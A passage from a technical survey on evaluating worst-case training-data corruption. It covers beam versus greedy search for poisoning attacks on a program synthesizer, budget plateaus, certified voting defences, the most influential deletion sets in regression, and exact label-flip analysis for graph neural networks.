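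The cause is an extra beam member whose extensions look better than they are. Lemons and colleagues call these extensions cuckoo nodes, because they push better candidates out of the beam as a cuckoo chick pushes other eggs out of a nest. Here is an invented example with a budget of three edits. Letters stand for edits, numbers measure damage, and any combination not shown scores too low to matter.

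| Round | Greedy search keeps | Beam search of width 2 keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A (0.10) | A (0.10) and C (0.08) |
| 2 | A+B (0.12) | C+D (0.20) and C+E (0.18) |
| 3 | A+B+F (0.50) | C+D+G (0.22) at best |

The wider beam keeps C, and C's two extensions push A+B out of the beam, though A+B would have led to the worst corruption. An evaluator who widened the beam would report less than half the damage that greedy search found.

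With a budget of two edits, a wider beam can't do worse than a narrower one if the search breaks ties in the same order at both widths. All first edits extend the same clean set, so after one round the wider beam contains everything in the narrower one, and in the second round it scores every pair that the narrower one scores. The problem therefore could not have arisen in Si and Zhang's comparison, which stops at two edits.

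Lemons and colleagues devised a variant, monobeam, that never does worse as the width grows. It fills the places in the new beam one at a time. Place 1 goes to the best extension of the member in place 1, place 2 goes to the best remaining extension of the members in places 1 and 2, and so on. Later places never affect earlier ones, so a beam of width w + 1 repeats everything a beam of width w does and adds one more candidate per round. In the example, A+B would fill place 1 and C+D would fill place 2, and the search would then find A+B+F.

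Merging duplicates needs more care in this variant, because a copy from a later place must not replace one from an earlier place. Corruption search can easily ensure this by going through the places in order and dropping the later copy, since a set of two edits can appear only in round two.

To provide this guarantee, monobeam fills each place in the beam from fewer candidates than an ordinary beam search can use. On the 15-puzzle with all moves weighted equally, it generally found longer solutions than ordinary beam search at the narrowest widths and caught up as the width increased. Lemons, Linares López and colleagues tested two compromises in *Trading Monotonicity for Cost in Beam Search*. One fills the first n places in the ordinary way and the rest monotonically, so the guarantee starts at width n. The other fills only the last n places in the ordinary way, which guarantees a result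 at least as good as monobeam would give with n fewer places. They measured how consistently solutions improved with width, on a scale where 1 means that no increase in width made the solution worse. Ordinary beam search scored 0.76 on the same puzzle, and the compromises scored 1.00 and 0.98 with n = 30.

Puzzle results do not predict how often a wider beam would miss damage in corrupted training data. An evaluator can guard against such misses without changing the algorithm by running beam search at widths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and reporting the most damaging corruption from any run. The widths add up to 63, so this takes about twice as many retrainings as the widest search alone.

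## Damage that stays flat and then jumps as the budget grows

Si and Zhang also attacked the synthesizer on two public collections of string tasks, where they did not choose the margins. On the first collection, almost no tasks broke at budgets up to a certain size, but all of them broke when the budget allowed one more edit. A range of budgets over which the worst-case damage D(k) stays the same is called a budget plateau.

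### Three training rows, then five

The first collection comes from SyGuS-Comp, a competition for program synthesizers. In 2016 the organisers added a track in which entrants have to find a program from examples alone (*SyGuS-Comp 2016*, 2016). One task, from Gulwani's work on the Excel add-in, is to turn "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F."

Si and Zhang took 80 files from this track. With three rows for training and one held out, 79 files gave a usable task, and the synthesizer solved all of them on clean data. Only 66 tasks remained with five training rows, because fewer files had enough rows.

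| Training rows | Outputs the adversary may change | Replacements tried per row | Tasks broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 1 of 79 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 79 of 79 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 66 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 66 of 66 |

Part of this pattern comes from how damage is scored. With one held-out row, accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so each task's curve has to be a step. But the scoring does not explain why so many tasks jump at the same budget.

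### Why the tasks break together

The corruption threshold is at most half the margin, rounded down, plus one. The margin cannot exceed the number of training rows, so changing a bare majority of the rows is enough for any rival whose outputs are in the pool. That means two edits for three rows and three edits for five rows.

This explains why every task broke at the higher budget. Almost nothing broke at smaller budgets, so the margins must also have been close to their maximum. If a rival had matched the target on two of the three rows, the margin would have been 1, and a single edit would have put the rival ahead. The search found such an attack on only one of 79 tasks. With five rows, two edits are enough to overcome any margin up to 3, and the search found no such case. In these tasks a wrong program is apparently wrong on nearly every row, probably because the names and phone numbers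 vary so much.

Going from three rows to five therefore protects against one more edit. A fourth row alone gives the same protection only if the synthesizer breaks ties in favour of the target.

Deletions and insertions fit the same arithmetic. Si and Zhang tried two deletions on the three-row tasks, and separately two insertions, and each attack broke 1 of 79 tasks. A deletion or insertion closes the gap between the two programs' errors by at most half as much as a changed output does, so two of them should break about the same tasks as one changed output. After deletions the rival program can only tie, so it also has to win the tie-break. The same task probably failed each time.

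Damage rose more gradually when the adversary changed inputs. Two changed inputs broke 27% of the three-row tasks, and three broke 87%. To help a rival program, the adversary needs an input that the rival maps to the row's existing output. In the place-name task, changing "Hong Kong" to "Kong Hong" while keeping the output "Hong" would favour the second-word program. A finite pool may contain such an input for some rows but not others, which would give the tasks different thresholds. The curve for the whole collection would then climb in stages, although each task still fails in one jump. Ten tasks did not fail even when the adversary could change all three inputs, which again suggests that the pool lacked useful edits.

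### What a zero depends on

The candidate pool varies across the four results in the table. Si and Zhang tried 100 replacement outputs per row at budget 1, but only two per row at budgets 2 and 3. Keeping 100 would have required much more computation. A five-row task has 50 possible corruptions of up to two edits if each row has two replacements, and 100,500 if each row has 100.

The small pool does not weaken the two results of 100%. The 0% result for five rows is much weaker evidence, because it is based on at most 50 corruptions per task. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 5.5%, but that range accounts only for the limited number of tasks, not for attacks that need an output outside the pool.

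The single failure at budget 1 is in a task where the user wants to remove a country name from the end of a string. Changing one output makes the synthesizer return the first word instead, which is wrong on the held-out row and on two thirds of 18 further inputs. A search with 20 candidates missed this attack, but one with 100 found it. Si and Zhang rank replacements by how much damage the program behind each one would do, so a harmful program with a large margin may rank above one that is slightly less harmful and much easier to install.

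The failure also depended on the synthesizer's language. At first the language had no operation for removing a country name, so the synthesizer could not solve this task even on clean data. After Si and Zhang added one, the synthesizer could solve the task, and an adversary could then make it fail. They conclude that evaluators should repeat a robustness test whenever the language changes. They then kept the language fixed and tested the synthesizer on 30 more files. It solved six, and changing two outputs was enough to make it fail on all six.

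With four or five training rows, no budget-1 attack succeeded. The extra rows may have protected the country-name task, or that task's file may have had too few rows for the larger training sets. The totals are compatible with either explanation.

### Playgol, where attacks are rare

The second collection, Playgol, is named after a program-learning system. *Playgol* (2019) tested that system on 94 real-world string tasks, and *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) adapted the data to test a different synthesizer. Si and Zhang used a version with 325 tasks, each with three training rows and two test rows.

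Their attack on outputs broke 8 of the 141 tasks that the synthesizer could solve on clean data, or 5.7%. This looks like the effect of one edit, because two edits to three rows would give almost any rival a majority. Random typos did damage in 7 of 705 trials, and random outputs from the attack's pool did damage in 5 of 705. The attack's damage rate was about 4.7 percentage points higher than that of typos, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 8.2. Still, at this budget about 94% of the solvable tasks survived an adversary who could choose the edit.

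The figure covers less than half of the collection. The synthesizer could not fit the training rows of 180 tasks, and for another four it fitted the training rows but failed on the test rows. Many of the rejected tasks need operations that its language lacks, such as looking up a value or deleting part of a word. A richer language would solve more of them but would also contain more rivals, so the failure rate could rise or fall.

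### What can go down as the budget goes up

Si and Zhang say their comparison of greedy, beam and exhaustive search shows a "non-monotone plateau", but they do not define the phrase. It cannot mean that worst-case damage falls as the budget grows, because a budget of "at most k edits" also allows every attack with fewer edits.

Other quantities can rise and then fall. Suppose a spam filter has three training messages, two of them spam, and the adversary may delete training messages. The filter gives all future mail the majority label of the messages that remain, or labels it all spam if the labels tie or no messages are left. As in the earlier toy example, 70% of held-out messages are spam.

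| Deletions, k | Highest damage with exactly k | D(k) | Gain from the k-th deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Deleting one spam message produces a tie, which changes nothing. Deleting both spam messages leaves one legitimate message, so the filter labels all mail legitimate and accuracy drops from 0.7 to 0.3. If the adversary has to delete all three messages, the filter labels everything spam again and the damage disappears.

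The gain from each extra edit goes up and then down here, as it does on the SyGuS tasks. With three rows, the first edit breaks 1 task and the second breaks the other 78, so a third adds no damage. An evaluator who raises the budget one edit at a time until the damage stops growing would stop too early.

The damage from exactly k edits also rises and falls as k grows. This matters for any search that reports only its final set, as Si and Zhang's published procedure does. On the toy filter with k = 3, such a search would report zero damage. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020), test error was 54.8% after one poisoned image was added to the training data, but 41.1% with 100 copies of the same image. An adversary allowed to add up to 100 images would add one. *Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) makes the same point about an attack that uses poisoned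 data to learn facts about the rest of a training set. Past a certain amount, more poison lowers the attack's accuracy, but the adversary can use less.

The success rate measured with a weak search can fall as the budget grows, even though the true rate cannot. Suppose that one of ten tasks has a margin of 1, and the output that breaks it ranks 60th among the replacements for its row. At budget 1, an evaluator searches 100 replacements per row and finds one failure in ten. At budget 2, she cuts the pool to two per row to save computation and finds none. The measured rate falls despite the stronger adversary, only because she changed the search. A wider beam can have the same effect, as Lemons and colleagues showed for puzzles.

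In Si and Zhang's comparison, when the margin is fixed, no success rate falls as the budget grows. Their phrase therefore best describes the gain per edit, since all of the gain comes from the second edit.

### Defences that create a plateau on purpose

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) reports budget plateaus in graph neural networks that were not designed to produce them. Voting defences create such plateaus by design. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a training set into disjoint groups, trains a separate classifier on each group and returns the class with the most votes. A fixed function of each example determines its group, so editing one example cannot move any of the others. Adding or removing an example therefore affects only one group and changes at most one vote.

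If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the number of changed votes that the result is certain to survive is

ρ = (v₁ − v₂ − 1)/2, rounded down.

At worst, each changed vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. After k changes the lead is v₁ − v₂ − 2k, and the winner is safe as long as the lead is at least one vote. If nine groups vote 7 to 2, the radius ρ is 2, because two changed votes leave the result at 5 to 4 and a third makes it 4 to 5. The margin of a synthesizer is calculated the same way, with rows in place of groups.

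Levine and Feizi's own formula adds one to the radius if the lead is even and the winner would win a tie. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies the same condition to language models, where the groups vote on the next piece of text.

The radius is measured in votes, so the evaluator must convert it into edits. If each edit affects only one group, a budget of k ≤ ρ is certified safe. Replacing an example counts as one removal and one addition, which may affect two groups. When the adversary can only change labels, Levine and Feizi assign examples to groups without looking at the label, so each change affects only one group. They also train every classifier on all the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at least half of the test images then had certificates against more than 300 changed labels.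 The corresponding figure for inserted or deleted images, where the adversary has more freedom, was nine.

The true plateau may be longer than the certificate guarantees, because the certificate assumes that one edit can turn a group's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with the number of label flips each group actually needs. If five groups agree and each takes three flips to turn, an adversary needs nine flips to turn a majority of three, but the standard certificate covers only two. In one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, ten groups withstood 219 flips for the median test image, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups.

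### Attacking the vote

Si and Zhang adapted this defence to program synthesis. Their version runs the synthesizer separately on each group of rows and compares the resulting programs by their outputs on a fixed list of inputs. Programs with the same outputs count as votes for the same candidate, even if their code differs. The defence returns the simplest program from the largest set of matching programs.

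The certificate guarantees only that the winner stays the same, so the certified result is correct only if the vote was already right on the clean data. It also requires the synthesizer to take its constants from the data before the adversary corrupts it. If the synthesizer took them from corrupted rows, one bad row could add new programs to every group's choices and change several votes at once.

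Si and Zhang tested the defence with three groups. They gave the adversary full knowledge of the defence and scored each corruption by the damage to the final vote. In a second version, the adversary did not know the grouping, and they averaged the results over eight random groupings.

| Tasks | Outputs changed | Accuracy without the vote | With the vote, known groups | With the vote, hidden groups |
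| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constructed, margin 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Constructed, margin 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| SyGuS, three rows | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the margin-1 tasks the vote undid all of the damage, although its lead averaged one vote, so its radius was zero and there was no certified guarantee. No edit in the pool changed the deciding vote, but a larger pool might contain one that does. At budget 2 the adversary could control two of the three groups, and the defence failed completely when the adversary knew the groups.

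The SyGuS tasks had three rows split into three groups, so each synthesizer saw a single example, which many programs fit. The average lead was 1.03 votes, about what you would get if 78 tasks split 2 to 1 and one was unanimous. Hiding the groups made no difference, since reshuffling single rows only changes the order of the votes. The vote also did not extend the plateau. At budget 1, accuracy under attack on these tasks was 98.7% both with and without it.

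Using overlapping groups to give each voter more data can be worse than not voting. Si and Zhang also tried a vote in which each synthesizer is given every row but one, and accuracy at budget 1 fell to 12.7%. They attribute the weak results of such methods to training sets too small to identify the program. The overlap probably also contributed, because with three rows, each corrupted row reaches two of the three voters.

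Even with more data, there is a tradeoff between the number of groups and the quality of each vote. The certificate can never cover a budget of more than half the number of groups, so a long plateau requires many groups. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, measured this tradeoff on Cora-ML, a network of research papers in seven classes. Splitting its training labels into 281 groups left about four labels in each. Even with 80 groups, accuracy fell to around 40%, compared with 79% for a model trained on all the labels.

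### Why greedy search would make a vote look stronger

A greedy attack that scores only the final vote would probably make a voting defence look stronger than it is. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. The certificate guarantees that every corruption within the radius scores zero, so greedy search has nothing to guide its first ρ edits and meets the same kind of score plateau as on the constructed tasks.

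Suppose each of the nine groups that voted 7 to 2 has ten rows, one of which decides its vote. The adversary needs three edits, all to decisive rows in groups that support the winner. A greedy search with random tie-breaks has to pick the first two rows at random, and both picks are right with probability (7/90)·(6/89), or about once in 190 attempts. An evaluator would see the defence survive three edits almost every time, although three edits can break it and its certificate covers only two.

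Greedy search would succeed in this example if it instead scored each edit by the remaining lead. Turning one vote cuts the lead from five to three, so the search would find a decisive row in each round and complete the attack after 90 + 89 + 88 = 267 trials. Each trial retrains only the group that contains the edited row.

The lead also stays flat, and so stops helping, if a group needs several edits before its vote changes. The evaluator then needs a score from inside each group. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have one for a type of classifier whose prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels. They show that the best possible attack on a single two-class model of this type is to flip the labels with the largest contributions first until the prediction changes. To attack the whole vote, they calculate how many flips each group needs and choose the combination of groups with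 the fewest total flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which they solve exactly in time that grows with the square of the number of groups.

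## Deleting data points from a regression: where greedy search does well and where it is trapped

Greedy search gets much more guidance from a regression than from a program synthesizer, because deleting almost any data point moves the estimated coefficient a little. Partial corruptions therefore seldom tie, and score plateaus are rare. Regression is also probably the best-studied case of worst-case data corruption. For one version of the problem, statisticians can now compute the exact worst case on data sets with millions of points, so they can measure how far greedy search falls short of it.

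The task is to find the k data points whose deletion changes a coefficient most. Konrad and Kuschnig call these points the most influential set. People who look for this set are usually worried about their own conclusions rather than an attacker. If an economist's finding that microcredit raises business profits depends on a handful of households, it may not hold for the next group of borrowers. Huang and colleagues note that in the microcredit trial mentioned earlier, dropping 15 of some 16,500 households gives a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

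### How deleting points moves a slope

The simplest regression fits a line through the origin, so its only coefficient is the slope, β. Least squares gives β = Σxy / Σx², where the sums run over all n points. Each point has a residual e = y − βx, its vertical distance from the line, and the products x·e add up to zero.

Suppose the evaluator deletes a set of points S. The new slope follows from the same formula, applied to the points she keeps. Writing y as βx + e turns it into

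new slope = β + (sum of x·e over the kept points) / (sum of x² over the kept points).

Because x·e adds up to zero over all the points, its sum over the kept points is minus its sum over the deleted ones. The slope therefore falls by

β − new slope = W(S) / G(S),

where W(S) is the sum of x·e over the deleted points and G(S) is the sum of x² over the kept points. The formula is exact, however many points she deletes, as long as G(S) stays above zero.

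A set of deletions can lower the slope in two ways. It can remove points that pull the line up, which raises W. It can also remove points far from x = 0, which hold the line in place. Removing these shrinks G and magnifies the effect of the other deletions. W and G are simple sums, but their ratio is not, so the effect of deleting one point depends on which others have already been deleted.

One-pass ranking ignores this dependence. It scores every point once, on the full data, and deletes the k points with the highest scores. The fastest version uses the influence score, which for this regression is x·e / Σx². A more accurate version uses the exact effect of deleting each point alone, x·e / (Σx² − x²).

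Greedy deletion with refitting accounts for the dependence by refitting the regression and rescoring the remaining points after each deletion. Exact search finds the best set of k points, either by trying every set or by proving that the sets it skips are no better.

### Masking, and why refitting helps

Masking occurs when one data point hides the influence of another, so that deleting the second appears to have little effect until the first has been deleted. A made-up data set of four points is enough to produce it. The regression line through the origin has a slope of 0.6, and the evaluator wants to know whether deleting two points can make the slope negative.

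| Point | Slope after deleting it alone | Slope after deleting it and P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P (4, 3.9) | 0.31 | – |
| Q (4, 2.9) | 0.50 | **−1.00** |
| R (1, 4.6) | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| U (2, −4.8) | 0.96 | 0.95 |

One-pass ranking deletes P and R, the two points whose individual deletion lowers the slope most, and the slope stays positive at 0.10. Greedy deletion also starts with P, but then refits the line and rescores the remaining points. Q is now by far the most influential, and deleting it lowers the slope to −1.00.

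P and Q are both at x = 4 and keep the slope of the fitted line high. Deleting Q lowers the slope by less than 0.1 while P is present, but by 1.3 once P has been deleted.

Huang and colleagues prove that masking can be almost total. They place two outliers at the same distant x, close to the line y = x, and move them further out. The sum of their individual effects on the slope tends to zero, because each outlier keeps the line in place when the other is deleted. The effect of deleting both tends to 1 minus the slope of the remaining points. If that slope is −1, deleting both changes the fitted slope by about 2, while one-pass ranking predicts almost no change. Stepwise deletion is a remedy for masking that Belsley, Kuh and Welsch suggested in 1980 for finding groups of outliers.

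### Tests in which only greedy deletion never failed

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods on six data sets, three simulated and three real. In every data set, deleting at most 1% of the points could change the sign of a coefficient. They counted a method as failing if deleting the points it suggested and refitting the regression did not change the sign.

Four of the methods use either one-pass ranking or greedy deletion, with either influence scores or exact single-point effects. The other three come from mathematical optimisation. NetApprox allows points to have fractional weights and estimates how little of the data must be removed for the coefficient to reach zero. FH-Gurobi solves a related problem in which each point is either kept or removed entirely, and a warm-start version begins from a fractional solution.

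The simulated data sets each combine 1,000 ordinary points with a few unusual ones.

- In the one-outlier set, the ordinary points follow a slope of −1 and a single point lies at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), which turns the overall slope to +1.
- In the two-group set, ten points lie far to the right of the others. The trend is downward within each group, but a line through both groups rises.
- In the low-spread set, the ordinary points have almost the same x, so the slope depends almost entirely on ten points a short distance away.

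The real data came from gene activity in the mouse visual cortex, house sales in Ames, Iowa, and body measurements of saltmarsh sparrows. The run times in the last column are for a separate simulated data set with 75,000 points and 50 covariates (explanatory variables).

| Method | One outlier | Two groups | Low spread | Genes | Houses | Sparrows | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
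| One-pass, influence scores | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | passed | 0.03 s |
| One-pass, exact effects | passed | failed | failed | failed | failed | passed | 0.05 s |
| Greedy, influence scores | failed | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed | 63 s |
| **Greedy, exact effects** | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed | 76 s |
| NetApprox | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed | failed | 1 hour |
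| FH-Gurobi | failed | failed | failed | failed | passed | failed | 4 min |
| FH-Gurobi, warm start | passed | passed | passed | failed | passed | failed | over 1 hour with 10 covariates |

Masking accounts for most of the one-pass failures. In the two-group set, one-pass ranking deleted eight of the ten distant points and two ordinary ones, and the slope fell only to 0.28. Deleting all ten distant points would have lowered it to −0.99. In the gene data, which have 65,539 points, one-pass ranking made all 656 allowed deletions and left the slope at 0.355, whereas greedy deletion brought it just below zero with 172.

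The one-outlier set shows a different weakness, in the influence score. An extreme outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual almost disappears. With the outlier at (10, 10), its influence score was 0.17, close to the true effect of 0.19. At (1,000,000, 1,000,000), the score was about two billionths, although deleting the point would have changed the slope by 2. Greedy deletion with influence scores also failed, because refitting can't correct this error when the budget is a single deletion.

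The optimisation methods failed for other reasons. They are designed to estimate how many points must be deleted, and they don't always identify which ones. On the sparrow data, deleting one bird out of about 130 was enough to change the sign. NetApprox correctly estimated that one deletion was enough but selected the wrong bird, and both versions of FH-Gurobi returned four birds, which is more than 1% of the data.

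Greedy deletion is fast for ordinary least squares because an update formula gives the exact effect of deleting each point, using only one fit. Greedy search therefore needs only one refit per deleted point, whereas the earlier estimate of 264,000 analyses for the microcredit trial assumed a new fit for every candidate.

These results are good evidence that refitting is worth the extra time, but weaker evidence of how often greedy deletion misses a damaging set. The researchers identified a real data set as fragile only when at least one method flipped the sign. If all seven methods had missed a damaging set, the data would have looked robust, and greedy deletion's failure would not have been counted. The test is also lenient, because greedy deletion passes if it flips the sign within the 1% allowance, even if a smaller set would have done the same. Huang and colleagues think this is the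 right standard, since an analyst would be about as worried to hear that three points in 10,000 can overturn a result as to hear that two can.

Refitting helps outside linear regression too. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares greedy search with refitting to one-pass ranking on three tasks: predicting the strength of concrete with linear regression, classifying waveforms with logistic regression, and recognising handwritten digits with a small neural network. The goal was to find the training examples whose deletion would most change the prediction for a given test input. At every number of deletions tried, greedy search with refitting changed the prediction more on average and won on more of the test inputs. The comparison doesn't include the best possible sets, so we can't tell from it how far greedy search was from the worst case.

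### A first deletion that greedy search cannot take back

Greedy deletion fails on another set of four points that look much like the ones above. The slope is 0.7, and the evaluator again asks whether two deletions can make it negative.

| Point | x·e | x² | Slope after deleting it alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (1, 3.7) | 3 | 1 | 0.450 |
| B (2, 2.4) | 2 | 4 | 0.478 |
| C (2, 2.4) | 2 | 4 | 0.478 |
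| D (2, −2.1) | −7 | 4 | 1.478 |

Greedy search first deletes A because that lowers the slope most. The best second deletion is then B or C, which are identical, and it lowers the slope to 0.075. The slope is still positive, so the search does not find two deletions that flip the sign.

Deleting B and C instead gives a slope of −0.1. For A and B, W = 5 and G = 8, so deleting them lowers the slope by W/G = 0.625. For B and C, W is only 4, but deleting them removes more of the total x², leaving G = 5, so the slope falls by 0.8.

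The best single deletion is A, the best pair is B and C, and the best three are A, B and C. These optimal sets are not nested, because the best pair leaves out A. Greedy search can only build nested sets, so after choosing A it misses the best pair at k = 2. It finds the best set again at k = 3, and would report that flipping the sign takes three deletions when it takes two.

Hu and colleagues prove that greedy search with refitting finds the best pair of points to delete in one kind of dataset, provided that the most influential single point belongs to that pair. In these datasets, all points but two lie exactly on a line, and the effects of those two partly cancel out, so deleting both changes a prediction less than deleting the stronger one alone. One-pass ranking can still choose both, because each looks influential by itself.

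After deleting the first point, a greedy search with exact scores tries every remaining point as the second. With a budget of two deletions, it can therefore go wrong only at the first step, as it does when it starts with A.

Duplicates are a common way for this to happen. Hu and colleagues calculate how much more m identical points do together than one of them does alone:

joint effect / single effect = m(1 − h) / (1 − m·h).

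Here h is the leverage of one copy, which in a regression through the origin is its share of Σx². B and C each have h = 4/13, so deleting both lowers the slope 3.6 times as much as deleting one, rather than twice as much. This ratio has no upper limit. Deleting ten copies with a leverage of 0.099 each would change the slope 901 times as much as deleting one, and a search that scores single deletions would detect almost none of that effect.

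Huang and colleagues used a tight clump of ten points to construct a data set on which greedy deletion fails even with exact effects. The other 1,000 points all had the same x, so the clump alone determined the slope, which was about 4.9 with the clump and zero without it. But deleting one point from the clump changed the slope less than deleting some of the ordinary points, so greedy search deleted those instead. When the ten points were more spread out, greedy deletion with exact effects found them all. Huang and colleagues looked for a realistic data set on which this method fails and did not find one.

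### Misleading steps and uninformative ones

The failure on A, B, C and D has a different cause from the failure on Si and Zhang's synthesizer. With the synthesizer, every first edit scored zero, so the scores could not guide the search to a useful one. Here the scores differ, and A is correctly scored as the most damaging single deletion, but deleting it first leads the search to a set that does less damage than the best one.

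The remedies also differ. Random tie-breaking would sometimes let greedy search succeed on the synthesizer, but in this regression the search would still fail on every run, because the only tie is between two identical points. The search needs a way to keep or recover an option that scored slightly worse at first, not a score that changes more smoothly.

A beam search of width 2 finds the best pair. After the first round it keeps two candidates, one that deletes A and one that deletes B (or C). In the second round it tries B with every partner, finds C, and reports a slope of −0.1. In general, if j other points each do more damage alone than any member of the best pair, the beam must be j + 1 wide to be sure of finding that pair. Letting the search put a point back would also work here, because after greedy search deletes A and B, restoring A and deleting C flips the sign of the slope.

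The clump of ten points would be much harder for a beam search, because the search would have to keep a set of only clump points through nine rounds while sets containing ordinary points scored higher.

### Exact search by repeated ranking

For a single slope, Konrad and Kuschnig find the best set of k deletions exactly, using Werner Dinkelbach's 1967 method for maximising ratios. An evaluator therefore no longer has to choose a beam width in this case.

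The method replaces "which set has the largest ratio?" with an easier question: can any set do better than a given value t? Since G(S) is positive, a set beats t exactly when

W(S) − t·G(S) > 0.

If T is the sum of x² over all the points, then G(S) is T minus the sum of x² over the deleted points. The left-hand side becomes

(sum of x·e + t·x² over the deleted points) − t·T.

The last term is the same for every set, and the rest is a sum with one term per deleted point. The evaluator can therefore maximise the sum by giving each point the score x·e + t·x² and choosing the k points with the highest scores. For a fixed t, the weight t on x² accounts for all the interactions between points.

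The algorithm starts with t = 0, takes the k points with the highest scores, and sets t to their actual ratio W/G. It then ranks the points again using the new t and repeats until the chosen set stops changing. On the four points with k = 2, it runs as follows.

| Round | t | Scores of A, B, C, D | Chosen pair | Fall in slope, W/G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 3, 2, 2, −7 | A and B | 5/8 = 0.625 |
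| 2 | 0.625 | 3.625, 4.5, 4.5, −4.5 | B and C | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.8, 5.2, 5.2, −3.8 | B and C | 4/5 = 0.8 |

In the first round the algorithm picks the same pair as greedy search. The larger t then gives more weight to x², which moves B and C ahead of A. Unlike greedy search, it chooses the whole set again in every round, so it can drop A.

The last round also proves that the answer is right. The highest possible value of W(S) − 0.8·G(S) is 5.2 + 5.2 − 0.8 × 13 = 0, so no pair of deletions can lower the slope by more than 0.8. If the algorithm finds no set of k points that flips the sign, the evaluator has a certificate that no such set exists for that regression, which greedy search can't provide.

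The exact method is also faster than greedy search. Konrad and Kuschnig report that it chose 100,000 deletions from a million points in less than 0.2 seconds, while a greedy implementation took about the same time to choose 50 from 10,000. In those tests, the exact method usually stopped after three rounds and never needed more than six.

### How much greedy search misses on real data

Konrad and Kuschnig checked greedy search against exact answers. They began with simulated data sets of at most 50 points and up to three deletions, small enough to try every possible set of deletions. In more than 10,000 runs of each design, their algorithm always matched exhaustive search. Greedy search sometimes returned a less damaging set, though they don't say how often.

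They then turned to seven randomised trials of microcredit, which are a demanding test because their results are fragile. Deleting a single observation changes the sign of the estimated effect in two of the trials, and 15 deletions are enough in all seven. Each trial has at least 961 observations, far too many for exhaustive search.

Greedy search fails most clearly in a trial from Mongolia, and only when the aim is to lower the estimated effect. The best set of points to delete changed sharply at one value of k, and greedy search couldn't follow because it can't restore points it has already deleted. The gap between the greedy and best results kept growing as k increased. Konrad and Kuschnig plot this gap without giving its size, so it is hard to judge how much it would matter to someone using the trial's results. When the aim was to raise the estimate, the best sets were often not nested,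 but greedy search stayed close to the maximum while choosing partly different points.

The best sets were often not nested in the other six trials either, but greedy search often came close to the maximum change. The same was true of most of the 30 further data sets, which range from 12 to almost 54,000 observations and include the saltmarsh sparrows. Greedy and exact search often deleted different points but usually changed the coefficient by similar amounts. Most breaks in nesting were short-lived, as in the four-point example, where greedy search is wrong for two deletions and right for three.

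This is consistent with the tests that greedy deletion passed. Greedy search with refitting is usually good enough for estimating roughly how fragile a coefficient is. But it may give the wrong records to an evaluator who wants to inspect or remove the ones responsible, even when the total damage is about right. In a case like Mongolia, it can get both the damage and the records wrong, with no sign of the error in its output.

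The exact algorithm covers fewer problems than greedy search because it handles only one coefficient at a time, and only when the effect of deletions has the form W/G. In a regression with several covariates, Konrad and Kuschnig first remove the part of x and y that the other covariates explain, then hold those adjustments fixed while they delete points. The answer is exact for the adjusted data, but a full refit would also change the adjustments and might favour deleting a different set of points. Even an intercept counts as a covariate here, since adjusting for it means subtracting averages that change when points are deleted.

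A fast exact method that works for every regression is unlikely to exist. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Moitra and Rohatgi that the time needed to decide whether k deletions can bring a coefficient to zero grows as a power of the number of points, and the power increases with the number of covariates. When a conclusion depends on the sign of a coefficient, Huang and colleagues recommend greedy deletion with exact effects, if the computation is feasible, together with plots of the data. For larger problems, they suggest that the much faster one-pass ranking may still be useful. In all of their simulated failures, the points that mattered had higher leverage than every ordinary point, so a plot would have shown them. An evaluator who sees a clump of such points can delete them all at once and refit, which tests the set that a one-point-at-a-time search is most likely to miss.

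## Label flips in graph neural networks, solved exactly

No simple formula gives the effect of a training-data edit on a neural network, so an evaluator normally has to retrain the network for every corruption she tries. Sabanayagam and colleagues avoided retraining for graph neural networks with very wide layers, and computed the exact worst case at each budget they tested. They found ranges of budget over which the worst case barely changes, and say that attacks had not shown these plateaus.

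### Node classification and label flipping

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph using each node's features and those of its neighbours. In the Cora-ML dataset, for instance, the nodes are research papers and the edges are citations. Someone labels a few papers by topic, and the model predicts the topics of the rest.

In a label-flipping attack, the adversary changes some of the training labels before training and leaves the features and edges alone. Each label can have a large effect because there are so few. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is a standard type of graph neural network. On the Karate Club network, a small social network, one well-chosen flip can cut a GCN's accuracy by 50%.

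With two classes, each label is +1 or −1 and can flip in only one way, so an exact search gives D(k) itself.

### From retraining to a solvable problem

The method has four steps.

**1. Replace the network with a kernel.** As a network's layers become infinitely wide, a fixed table of numbers, the neural tangent kernel, describes how the network trains. The entry Q_ij is large if a small change to the weights that raises the output for node i also raises it for node j. The table depends on the architecture, the features and the edges, so flipping labels can't change it.

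Sabanayagam and colleagues train with a soft-margin loss, which penalises a labelled node unless its output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. An infinitely wide network trained this way makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that uses Q as its kernel. Its prediction for a test node t is the sign of

p_t = sum of y_i·α_i·Q_ti over the labelled nodes i,

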